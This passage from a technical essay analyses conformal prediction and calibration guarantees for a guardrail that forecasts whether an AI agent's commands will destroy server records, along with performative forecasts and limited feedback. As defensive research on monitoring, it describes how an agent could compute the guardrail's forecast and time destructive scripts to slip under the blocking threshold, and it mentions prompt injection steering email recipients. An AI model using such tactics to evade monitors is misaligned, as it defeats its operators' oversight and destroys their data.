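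The prior matters most when the data can't distinguish between theories. The two theories described earlier make the same forecasts for every observation so far, but tampering with the logs is a harm under only one of them. A predictor built on either theory therefore passes every test on the existing records. Indistinguishability gives no reason to prefer one theory or to keep weight on both, as a posterior does.

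## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and under which assumptions?

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of answers, whereas a posterior that keeps weight on several theories expresses it as probabilities. Suppose a predictor estimates how many gigabytes of data each server command will delete. An estimate of 10 GB doesn't show how wrong it may be. A conformal method could replace it with a range from 7 to 13 GB, and would guarantee that such ranges contain the true amount at a rate the operator chose, such as 95%. This rate is called coverage.

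The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained predictor and n held-out cases, which have known outcomes and played no part in the training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits the predictor's output. For a number, this can be the distance between the answer and the estimate. For a label, it can be one minus the probability that the predictor gave to that label.
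2. Compute the score of the true answer in each held-out case.
3. Sort these scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the error rate the operator accepts.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 held-out commands and an error rate of 5%, k is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 3 GB, a command estimated at 10 GB gets a range of 7 to 13 GB.

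### The rank argument

The proof of coverage pools the new command with the 999 held-out ones, giving 1,000 scores of true answers. If the data are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the new command's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 1,000th. The range contains the true amount exactly when the new score is among the 950 smallest, which has probability 950/1,000, or 95%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no two scores are equal, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If k is larger than n, which happens at 95% coverage with fewer than 19 held-out cases, the method must output every possible answer.

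The coverage guarantee holds even if the predictor is wrong, though a false model makes the sets larger. For example, a predictor that estimates that every command deletes 0 GB has errors equal to the true amounts. If 95% of commands delete at most 40 GB, its ranges run from 0 to about 40 GB and still have 95% coverage. The guarantee also holds when the score comes from a Bayesian posterior whose hypotheses are all false.

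Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability instead of realizability, and exchangeability is much easier to ensure by design. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next. If an operator holds out a random part of last month's log, the held-out commands are exchangeable with the rest of that month's. Next month's commands may not be, because the agent could have learned new habits by then.

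*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that any procedure with guaranteed coverage on all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction with some choice of score.

### Good and bad held-out sets

The 95% is an average over all the held-out sets that the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one of them, and its coverage may be higher or lower. For independent draws from one distribution, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) includes a short proof of how much it varies. Replace each held-out score by the share of the population with a lower score. These shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage equals the kth smallest of them, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With k = 950 and n = 999, its mean is 95% and its standard deviation is

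√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. Roughly one held-out set in 50 gives a coverage below 93.5%. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution and leaves its lower tail alone.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that a stricter threshold can also limit the chance that coverage falls below a target. An operator who wants to be 99% sure of at least 95% coverage should use about the 965th smallest score instead of the 950th. This requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone is not enough.

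Full conformal prediction, an older and slower version, uses all the data both to fit the predictor and to compute the scores. It has the same average coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a badly designed score, it can reach that average while covering nothing for nearly 5% of the datasets it could receive.

### Where the errors fall

A 95% guarantee also doesn't restrict which cases make up the other 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

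The problem is worse when the harmful outcome is rare. If we apply split conformal prediction to the constant guardrail, which gives every command a 0.5% risk, with "safe" and "lost" as the possible answers, then "safe" always scores 0.005 and "lost" always scores 0.995. Since almost all held-out commands were safe, the threshold is 0.005, and every command gets the set {safe}. These sets contain the correct answer for 99.5% of commands, well above the target, but are wrong for every command that destroys records.

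Vovk's remedy is to compare each answer only with held-out cases that had the same outcome. A command's set then includes "lost" if the score of "lost" is no higher than the threshold computed from past losses. 95% of destructive commands will have "lost" in their sets, provided there are enough past losses to compute the threshold. For the constant guardrail, every command now gets the set {safe, lost}, which accurately reflects how little that guardrail can distinguish. The sorting guardrail, which gives backup commands a 4.1% risk and the rest 0.1%, does better if the coverage target for losses is lowered to 80%. It then puts "lost" only in the sets of backup commands, because these account for 82% of the losses.

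### Why no method can cover every individual case

Ideally, coverage would be 95% for each command separately, given everything the log records about it. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and then Vovk, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions, unless exactly the same case recurs repeatedly.

The proof takes any command that has probability zero of recurring exactly, and any answer, such as 5,000 GB. It then alters the world so that one case in a million is exactly this command, which always deletes 5,000 GB. Everything else stays the same. A sample of 1,000 cases leaves out the special case 99.9% of the time, so a method nearly always receives the same data in both worlds. In the altered world, 5,000 GB is always the correct answer for this command, so the method must include it at least 95% of the time. It must therefore include it almost as often in the original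 world. Making the special case still rarer shrinks the difference toward zero, so the method must include 5,000 GB at least 95% of the time in the original world too.

The choice of 5,000 GB was arbitrary, so the method must also include every other amount 95% of the time. For labels, Vovk's version implies that a set drawn from ten possible labels contains at least 9.5 of them on average. Such sets are useless, since a method could do just as well by ignoring the data and listing every answer 95% of the time and none the rest of the time. This applies to every distribution without recurring cases, however smooth, because the method has to guard against hidden spikes everywhere.

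A weaker guarantee is nearly as hard to achieve. Barber and colleagues considered methods that reach 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running split conformal prediction at 99.5% is an easy way to do this, because even if all the errors fall in one group with a tenth of the cases, the error rate there is only 0.5% / 0.1 = 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution, measured by the average length of the ranges. For groups as small as 1% of the population, the same approach requires 99.95% coverage overall.

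### Coverage for chosen groups

The impossibility results cover all groups of a given size, including absurd ones. As with multicalibration, the operator can avoid them by choosing a limited collection of groups. If the groups don't overlap, the operator can compute a separate threshold for each. If they do, Barber and colleagues give each case the largest threshold among its groups. They found that the resulting ranges are close to the best of their type if the collection is simple enough relative to the number of held-out cases. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way. When the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of data points, a version of the impossibility result applies again.

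Taking the largest threshold makes prediction sets larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead fits one threshold function to all the groups together, so that a case's threshold is the sum of contributions from its groups. The fit uses quantile regression, which for 95% coverage penalizes a score above its threshold 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below. At the best fit, about 5% of the scores in each group lie above their thresholds, because otherwise changing that group's contribution would lower the total penalty. To treat the new case like the held-out ones, the method includes it in the fit and repeats the fit for each answer the case might have.

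For every group G in the chosen collection, the coverage then satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of G)

With 20 groups and 9,999 held-out commands, coverage for a group that contains a tenth of all commands is between 95% and 97%. For a group with 1% of the commands, the lower limit still holds, but the upper limit is above 100%, so the sets may be far too large. A randomized version achieves exactly 95% coverage in each group.

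The same method protects against some changes in the population. In the earlier example, if the backup commands and the rest are both groups in the collection, 95% coverage in each group implies 95% coverage on each server farm, whatever its mix of commands. Gibbs and colleagues prove this for every way of reweighting the cases that belongs to a chosen class. The relation between a case and its outcome must stay the same, as with outcome indistinguishability.

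Without such corrections, a wrong model determines where the errors fall, and more data don't help. In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that for ordinary split conformal prediction, the coverage of each kind of case converges to a fixed value as the data grow. If the model is misspecified, for example a straight line fitted to a curve, this value can be far from the target for some cases, even though misspecification doesn't harm average coverage. They propose training a second model to predict which cases the sets will miss, so that the operator at least knows where coverage falls short.

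### Dropping exchangeability

An agent that changes its habits can break exchangeability, and one that searches for commands the predictor misjudges will break it deliberately. The operator can watch for this by betting on the rank of each new score among the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, that rank is unpredictable, so nobody can expect to profit from these bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 100 is then at most 1%. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, growth that large is therefore good evidence that the data have changed.

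Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give up on exchangeability altogether. Their method adjusts the error rate that it uses to set the threshold. Let α be the target, α_t the rate in use at round t, and err_t equal 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 if it doesn't. After each round,

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss for every nine hits keeps it steady.

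The bound on the long-run error follows from the fact that α_t can't wander off. If it falls below 0, the set includes every answer, so there is no miss and α_t rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so there is a miss and α_t falls. Since no step is larger than γ, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (Tα − number of misses)

The left-hand side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size. Dividing by γT,

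| (number of misses)/T − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If α₁ is also 10%, then after 10,000 rounds the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points, so the realized error is between 8.2% and 11.8% on any sequence. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 18 points, which is too loose to be useful.

This guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome. An adversary that sees each forecast first can prevent calibration, which has to hold separately at every forecast value. This guarantee concerns only the total number of misses, and the method can always stop the misses by including every possible answer in the set.

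Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock price volatility, using a standard financial model refitted each day to the last 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four for which a fixed 10% rate clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where the fixed method failed to cover the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows for every stock.

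### A guarantee that is too easy to meet

A forecaster can satisfy the long-run guarantee without looking at any data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a strategy that outputs the largest possible set in 90% of the rounds and the smallest in the other 10%. If a forecaster repeatedly outputs nine sets containing every possible outcome and then one empty set, it gets 90% coverage on every sequence, but the sets give no information about the outcomes.

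Adaptive conformal inference can come close to this. Angelopoulos and colleagues study a variant that adjusts the threshold directly, by a constant step. They show that even on independent draws from one distribution, the coverage of the next set never stops swinging between near 0% and near 100%. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate stops the swings when the data are stable, but it also makes the method slower to react when the data change.

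A guarantee on the average over time also allows a long run of misses. With the numbers above, 1,800 hits in a row would raise α_t from 0.1 to 1, and it would then take more than 200 misses in a row to bring α_t below zero. A guardrail could therefore be wrong 200 times in a row after weeks of being right and still meet its guarantee.

One way to exclude the trivial alternating strategy is to require low regret as well. The usual loss for 90% coverage is 0.9 for each unit by which the score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Suppose every estimate is off by 5 GB and the largest possible error is 10 GB. A constant threshold of 5 GB has zero loss. The alternating strategy has a loss of 0.5 in each of nine rounds and 4.5 in the tenth, so its regret grows by an average of 0.9 per round.

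Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage, however. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) discusses a forecaster whose threshold at round t is too high by 1/√t. After a million rounds its total regret is at most 200, or 0.0002 per round, yet it has covered the truth every time instead of 90% of the time. The paper shows that low regret of a stricter kind, which replaces each penalty function with its linear approximation at the threshold in use, does imply coverage for any online method. It then treats choosing thresholds as investing in two imaginary stocks, one that pays off after misses and one that pays off after hits. The resulting method has no step size to tune, and in the paper's experiments it consistently balanced coverage and set size better than earlier methods.

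Other methods aim for guarantees over shorter periods. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run several copies of their update with different step sizes and favour those that did well recently. The regret is provably small on every stretch of a given length, so good results at other times can't offset bad results within one stretch. The 2023 paper that describes the trivial strategy bounds the regret on stretches of every length, though Liu and colleagues note that its method requires the largest possible error to be known in advance.

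Multivalid coverage also addresses this weakness. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines it as correct coverage within each chosen group and also among the cases that received the same threshold. The alternating strategy fails this test because its all-inclusive sets have 100% coverage and its empty sets have none. Multivalid coverage is the equivalent of multicalibration for prediction sets. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) achieves it against an adversary, with an error of about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, over the n rounds that share a group and threshold. No method can improve on the 1/√n rate, because chance alone causes errors of this order even when the true probabilities are known. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, coverage may be off by 10 percentage points for a group and threshold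 that come up 100 times, and by 1 point for those that come up 10,000 times.

### From missed answers to expected harm

Guardrail operators care more about losses than about sets of answers. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and others published in 2024, extends the rank argument to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) summarizes the method as selecting a level of caution that keeps the expected loss below a user-set limit, provided that the data are exchangeable.

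For the guardrail, let the loss be 1 if it allows a command that destroys records and 0 otherwise, and let the limit be 0.1% of all commands. With n held-out commands, the operator picks the most permissive blocking threshold for which

(held-out losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.001

The added 1 stands for the new command, whose loss is unknown but can't be more than 1. With 9,999 held-out commands, of which about 50 are destructive, the guardrail may let through at most nine destructive ones. The sorting guardrail lets through about 90 in 100,000, or about nine in 9,999, so it is right at the limit. The constant guardrail can only allow all commands or none, so it has to block them all. Risk control therefore distinguishes between the two guardrails, which calibration could not do.

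The limit applies to losses as a share of all commands, including those the guardrail blocks. If a guardrail allows only 1% of commands, losses on 0.1% of all commands could mean that one in ten allowed commands is destructive. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a phone, therefore targets the rate of harm among executed actions. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim for a limit of this kind that holds at every round for language models that keep learning while in use. For each possible threshold, they run a betting process of the kind that Ville's inequality controls, and they deploy the most permissive threshold that the bets have certified so far.

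An average over all of an agent's actions can hide rare dangerous parts, as happened with the backup commands under the constant guardrail. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent that calls tools such as an email program. Text from an untrusted web page may influence the body of a message but should never determine the recipient. A single limit on failures across the whole call can be met despite failures in the recipient field, because many other fields are harmless. The method therefore sets a separate threshold and limit for each role a field can play, and pools only the rarest roles. In tests with six language models on two collections of attacks, it stayed within these separate limits more consistently than the other methods did.

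Conformal guarantees need some substitute for exchangeability when an agent acts in steps, because each step depends on the ones before. For this reason, *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which is about deciding when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, offers no conformal guarantee. It aims instead for good average calibration, which it acknowledges is a weaker property.

### Experiments on language models

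Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to free text in 2024. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and removes the least certain ones, with a threshold chosen so that all the remaining claims are correct in a target share of answers. An empty answer always meets this standard because it contains no false claims, just as a set of every possible label always includes the right one. Later work still sets modest targets. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) used 80% in a test on long answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, so one filtered answer in five may still contain an error.

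Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test because the possible answers are fixed. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. They varied only the temperature, which controls how much probability a model assigns to its top answers, and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Three levels of precision and four temperatures gave 12 configurations.

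The table shows coverage on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, with a 90% target. The models always answered at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, while the configuration used for the held-out questions varied:

| Held-out questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Same configuration | 90.2% |
| Other configurations, average | 63.9% |
| Other configurations, worst | 50.8% |

The scores had changed even though the questions came from the same source and the models were the same. Suppose that at a temperature of 2, a model assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer and 70% to a wrong one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds between them to the fourth power, which reduces the right answer's probability to about 3%. A threshold of 20% would include the right answer at a temperature of 2 but exclude it at 0.5.

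The loss of coverage varied: some mismatches reduced it only slightly, and some even produced sets that were too large, so an operator can't correct for them with one fixed margin. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest repair computes a threshold for each listed configuration and uses the largest. This restores the guarantee for all of them but makes the sets larger. An operator who knows the configuration can calibrate on it instead, but a company that rents a model through the internet may never learn that its provider has changed the precision.

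Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, found that standard conformal sets often fall short of their target coverage when the new questions come from a different field than the held-out ones. Giving more weight to held-out questions that resemble the new one made coverage more reliable on MMLU, an older exam benchmark, especially when the fields were far apart. This works only if the held-out data include similar questions.

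When nobody knows how the data have changed, a few labelled examples from the new distribution help more than a clever weighting of the old data. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital and used it on a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images from the new mixture, standard conformal prediction met its 90% coverage target on average, because its guarantee does not require the model to be correct. But its coverage was too low on the images for which the classifier was unreliable.

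Their remedy uses some of the new labels to train a second model that predicts where the classifier will fail, and the rest to set the threshold. Coverage on the unreliable images rose, and the sets stayed about as small. The method allows any difference between the training data and the new population, but the labels that set the threshold must come from the population where the classifier will be used.

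## Do the guarantees hold when predictions change outcomes or outcomes are never seen?

All the guarantees so far compare forecasts with outcomes. For a guardrail, this comparison can fail in two ways. An operator who sees a forecast of 4% may make an extra backup before running the command, so the forecast changes the outcome. And if the guardrail blocks a command, we never learn whether the command would have destroyed anything.

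### When the forecast leaks

The online guarantees hold even against an opponent who has seen every past forecast. Foster and Vohra's forecaster stays calibrated because the opponent must fix each outcome before seeing the forecast drawn for that round. A published forecast of an election or a bank run lacks this protection because people read it before they act. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call such forecasts leaky.

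As shown earlier, an adversary who sees a leaked forecast can prevent ordinary calibration by making it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Smooth calibration is still possible. Foster and Hart construct a deterministic forecaster that uses only a fixed number of recent rounds and keeps the smooth calibration error low whatever the adversary does. A leak gives the adversary no advantage against this forecaster, because anyone who knows a deterministic method can compute its next forecast anyway.

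Smooth calibration may not protect a guardrail that blocks scripts at a sharp threshold, just as it didn't protect the driver who fits snow chains at 50%. Suppose an agent can compute the forecast before it writes a script that the guardrail can't read. It can then write a destructive script whenever the forecast is below the blocking threshold and a harmless one otherwise, so the guardrail allows every destructive script and blocks every harmless one.

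Outcomes usually depend on forecasts in a less adversarial way. Suppose the chance of an event is a fixed, continuous function g of the forecast. When the forecast is near c, the event happens at a rate near g(c), so the smooth calibration error can be low only if g(c) is close to c for most forecasts. Most forecasts must therefore be approximate fixed points of g, which means they remain approximately correct after people react to them. There may be several such forecasts, with very different consequences.

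### Two honest forecasts of a bank run

A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. Content recommendations can be self-fulfilling, and traffic predictions can turn out wrong because they send drivers elsewhere. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that forecasting social events differs from forecasting natural ones. In 1954, Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that if the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, some prediction will match the outcome it causes.

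Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three such predictions. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes the probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

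The table applies this formula to 1,000 such banks:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected runs | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 81 | 0.079 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 600 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 900 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 946 | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all perfectly calibrated, but 60% is unstable. If the newspaper publishes last year's frequency of runs as this year's forecast, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually to about 10%. One that starts at 70% rises to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually to about 90%. The two stable forecasts are tied on both calibration and Brier score, but publishing 90% causes 800 more runs than publishing 10%.

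Rewarding the AI for its score after publication makes the problem worse. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is 100%, because it makes a run almost certain and therefore easy to predict. Only 94.6% of the banks then suffer a run, so this forecast is not even calibrated.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule has cases where the best-scoring forecast differs from the only self-consistent one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no events on which forecasts have limited influence, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. They proved that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

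### Calibrated on outcomes that the forecaster caused

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing how people will react to its forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, runs an online calibration algorithm for n rounds, with each forecast influencing its own outcome. The final predictor handles each new case with one of the n earlier prediction rules, drawn at random. For any finite list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, this predictor is multicalibrated on the outcomes it causes, with error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Outcomes may change abruptly as the forecast changes, so this result doesn't need the continuity that the 1954 argument required.

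Such a predictor can still be as inaccurate as possible. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster that chooses at random, with equal probability, between 50% and a very slightly higher value passes every continuous test almost perfectly, but its Brier score is about 0.25. If it had always forecast 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time and its score would have been 0.01. Perdomo shows that multicalibration ensures only performative stability, meaning no rival rule in a comparison class would have had a lower squared error on the same data, even though using a rival rule would have produced different data.

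Good calibration after deployment can be a sign that a predictor is useless. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that if a medical risk model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it does not improve their treatment decisions. If doctors used the forecasts to treat high-risk patients better, fewer of those patients would suffer the predicted outcome, and the forecasts would become too high.

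The same can happen on the server. Suppose an operator makes an extra copy of the records before any command with a forecast above 2%, and this lowers the loss rate of backup commands from 4.1% to 1%. The 4.1% forecast is now about four times the observed rate because it prompted the operator to make copies. If someone recalibrates it to 1%, the operator stops making copies and the loss rate returns to 4.1%. A better forecaster would give the risk both with and without the extra copy.

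Kim and Perdomo (2022) generalize this idea in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. Their predictor gives the probability of the outcome under each available decision, and users then choose decisions according to their own loss functions. For example, one loss function may penalize runs while another rewards them. They call the predictor a performative omnipredictor if it extends an ordinary omnipredictor's guarantee to decisions that change outcomes.

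Kim and Perdomo do not assume realizability, and show why this matters with a decision that helps half of a population and harms the other half equally. A logistic regression without an interaction term predicts a 50% chance for everyone under every decision, so its predictions can't help choose a decision, whatever the goal. A performative omnipredictor avoids this failure.

The guarantee has two conditions. First, a decision may change the outcome of its own case but not which cases come later. This is doubtful for an agent that adapts to a guardrail. Second, the training data must come from decisions assigned at random, so the newspaper would have to publish randomly chosen forecasts for many banks, including forecasts of 90% that cause runs. A user who cares only about preventing runs would then publish a forecast of about 1%, which is false but causes fewer runs than the honest forecast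 of 10%.

### Training that ignores consequences

The 2026 design for the Scientist AI limits the choice to forecasts that the predictor would still endorse after their release. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of the results of deploying its answers. This rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their errors after deployment. The predictor treats the release of an answer as an intervention, so it can estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes 10%, and separately if it publishes 90%. An outer layer of ordinary code then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

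q = Q(run | the system publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's probability. If several values satisfy this condition, the layer must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If none does, it can release the value that comes closest.

For the bank, the layer would choose 10% over 60% and 90%, which calibration alone couldn't do. But the choice is only as good as the predictor's estimate of how depositors will react. If nobody has ever published a 90% forecast, the data contain no frequency to check that estimate against.

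Online calibration conflicts with this design because it learns from outcomes after deployment, including those that its own forecasts influenced. It is less dangerous than rewarding the predictor for its score, because a calibration algorithm adjusts forecasts to match frequencies and so would not settle on 100% to make runs easier to predict. But it may settle on any self-consistent forecast, depending on where it starts. A newspaper that starts at 70% and keeps correcting its forecast ends up near 90%, although nobody chose that outcome. Bengio and colleagues prevent this kind of learning within a training run by fixing the dataset before training starts.

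Multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and split conformal prediction can work on such a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues list calibration on the fixed data among the criteria that the outer layer may use. This approach complies completely with the ban, but the guarantee covers only the conditions that held when the data were collected. If releasing forecasts changes the risk of otherwise identical cases, the guarantee no longer holds.

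The outer layer could instead correct the forecasts after deployment without changing the predictor. Foster and Hart's two-neighbour rule needs only a running tally for each forecast value, which is easy to audit. If people see the forecasts before the outcomes, the layer could use a deterministic algorithm for smooth calibration. The requirement of explicit, audited criteria seems to permit this, although Bengio and colleagues' examples rely on fixed data or on the predictor's own estimates.

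Such a layer would keep the online guarantee for the forecasts it releases, but those forecasts would no longer be the predictor's estimates of the posterior. The layer could also drift from one self-consistent forecast to another. To prevent this, developers could let it choose 10% on safety grounds and then move the forecast by at most a few percentage points. The online guarantee would then fail on any sequence that needs a larger correction.

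Retraining offers a slower correction. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add outcomes observed after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. No single training run then rewards the predictor for its effects, but a series of runs can still form a feedback loop. The newspaper that publishes last year's frequency is in effect retraining once a year. Recording each published forecast next to its outcome helps, because a causal model can learn that the forecasts caused some of the outcomes. This works only if the published forecasts varied enough to show their effects. Developers' reasons for replacing a predictor also matter. If they keep discarding predictors with poor results in deployment, they are selecting by consequences, even though each training run complies with the ban.

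For a guardrail, combining a tightly limited correction in the outer layer with occasional retraining seems the most sensible compromise. It can fix errors that fixed data would never reveal, and people can inspect the part of the system that reacts to its own effects. But it lacks the full online guarantee, and there is no proof that the retrained predictors will settle on a safe forecast.

### Outcomes that blocking hides

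All these corrections require outcomes, and a guardrail never observes the outcome of a command it blocks. Suppose a software update makes backup commands as safe as the others, so their true risk falls from 4.1% to 0.1%. The sorting guardrail keeps blocking them, so the logs never contain the outcomes that would show its forecast is now too high. Its record on allowed commands still looks perfect. Such an overestimate can persist forever, whereas forecasts that are too low eventually show up as losses in the logs.

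Several conformal prediction results cover limited feedback. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) considers a system that retrieves a set of documents for a user, who can point out the right one only if it is in the set. Its coverage guarantee requires the data to be drawn independently from one distribution.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes that condition and allows an opponent who adapts to the learner's earlier choices. It treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, with each possible threshold as an arm. If the prediction set contains the right answer, the learner can work out how every other threshold would have done. Otherwise, it still knows that every smaller set would have missed the answer too. The miss rate exceeds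 its target by at most the average regret plus a term that shrinks to zero. In experiments, the method performed about as well as one that always saw the right answer.

A guardrail gets even less feedback, because blocking a command doesn't reveal whether the block was a mistake. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer case. In each round, the learner either outputs a prediction set or obtains the right answer, but not both, so it never finds out whether its sets were correct. The work is meant for systems where a monitor that needs little compute handles most inputs to a language model and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model.

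The algorithm requests the answer at random, with probability T^(−1/3) in each of T rounds. With a million rounds, the probability is 1%, which gives about 10,000 requests. Each answer shows how every threshold would have performed in that round. The algorithm multiplies the losses from these rounds by 100, so its estimate of each threshold's total loss is correct on average, even though it never receives about 99% of the answers.

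To turn this into a coverage guarantee, Skalse and colleagues give each correct set a reward between β and 1, with more for a tighter threshold. Misses and questions earn nothing. A learner that always outputs every possible answer earns exactly β per round. If the algorithm's average regret is r, it therefore earns at least β − r per round, and since a correct set earns at most 1, its coverage is at least β − r. With K possible thresholds, the expected regret satisfies

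r ≤ (1 + 2√(ln K)) / T^(1/3)

For 100 thresholds and a million rounds, this is about 5.3%, so setting β to 95% guarantees an expected coverage of at least 89.7%, even when each question counts as a miss. Choosing the questions more cleverly can't improve the worst-case rate. But the proof requires the whole sequence to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent that adapts to the guardrail. Yang and colleagues' method allows such an agent but requires feedback on its misses.

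Exploration takes only time and money if an expert can review the blocked commands or the operator can run them on a copy of the server. Otherwise, the operator has to run some of them on the real server. Out of a million commands, 100,000 touch the backups, and running a random 1% of those would destroy records about 41 times if the risk is still 4.1%. This is a modest addition to the roughly 900 destructive commands per million that the sorting guardrail already lets through. The operator could also start with only 100 of the blocked commands. If the risk were still 4.1%, there would be only a 1.5% chance of all 100 running safely, so that result would be good evidence that the forecast is out of date.

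Kim and Perdomo's guarantee requires more exploration because each decision in their training data is assigned with equal probability. In a trial with 100,000 server commands, about 50,000 would run without any guardrail, resulting in about 250 losses.

### Questions that no outcome can settle

Running a random sample of blocked commands shows how often such commands would have caused harm, but not whether an AI agent intended it. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so a predictor can only infer their probability. Calibration and conformal prediction can't be used to check that probability, because there is no recorded outcome to compare it with.

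A posterior still gives an answer, because its theories connect intentions with observable behaviour, but the relative probabilities of theories that predict the same behaviour depend only on the prior. Developers could instead calibrate forecasts of something observable, such as whether a suspected agent later tries to disable the logs. The guarantee would then cover forecasts of those attempts, and applying it to intentions would require a further assumption about how the attempts relate to intentions.

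Bengio and colleagues suggest another kind of statement that has a definite answer. Given the prior and the data, "the posterior probability that this agent intends to deceive its operator is below 5%" is a mathematical claim that enough computation could settle. Developers could check whether 90% of the claims to which the predictor gives a 90% chance are true. The check would work only for claims simple enough to compute, and it would measure agreement with the posterior, which may itself be wrong about the agent.

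## How much do the guarantees say about rare and severe harms?

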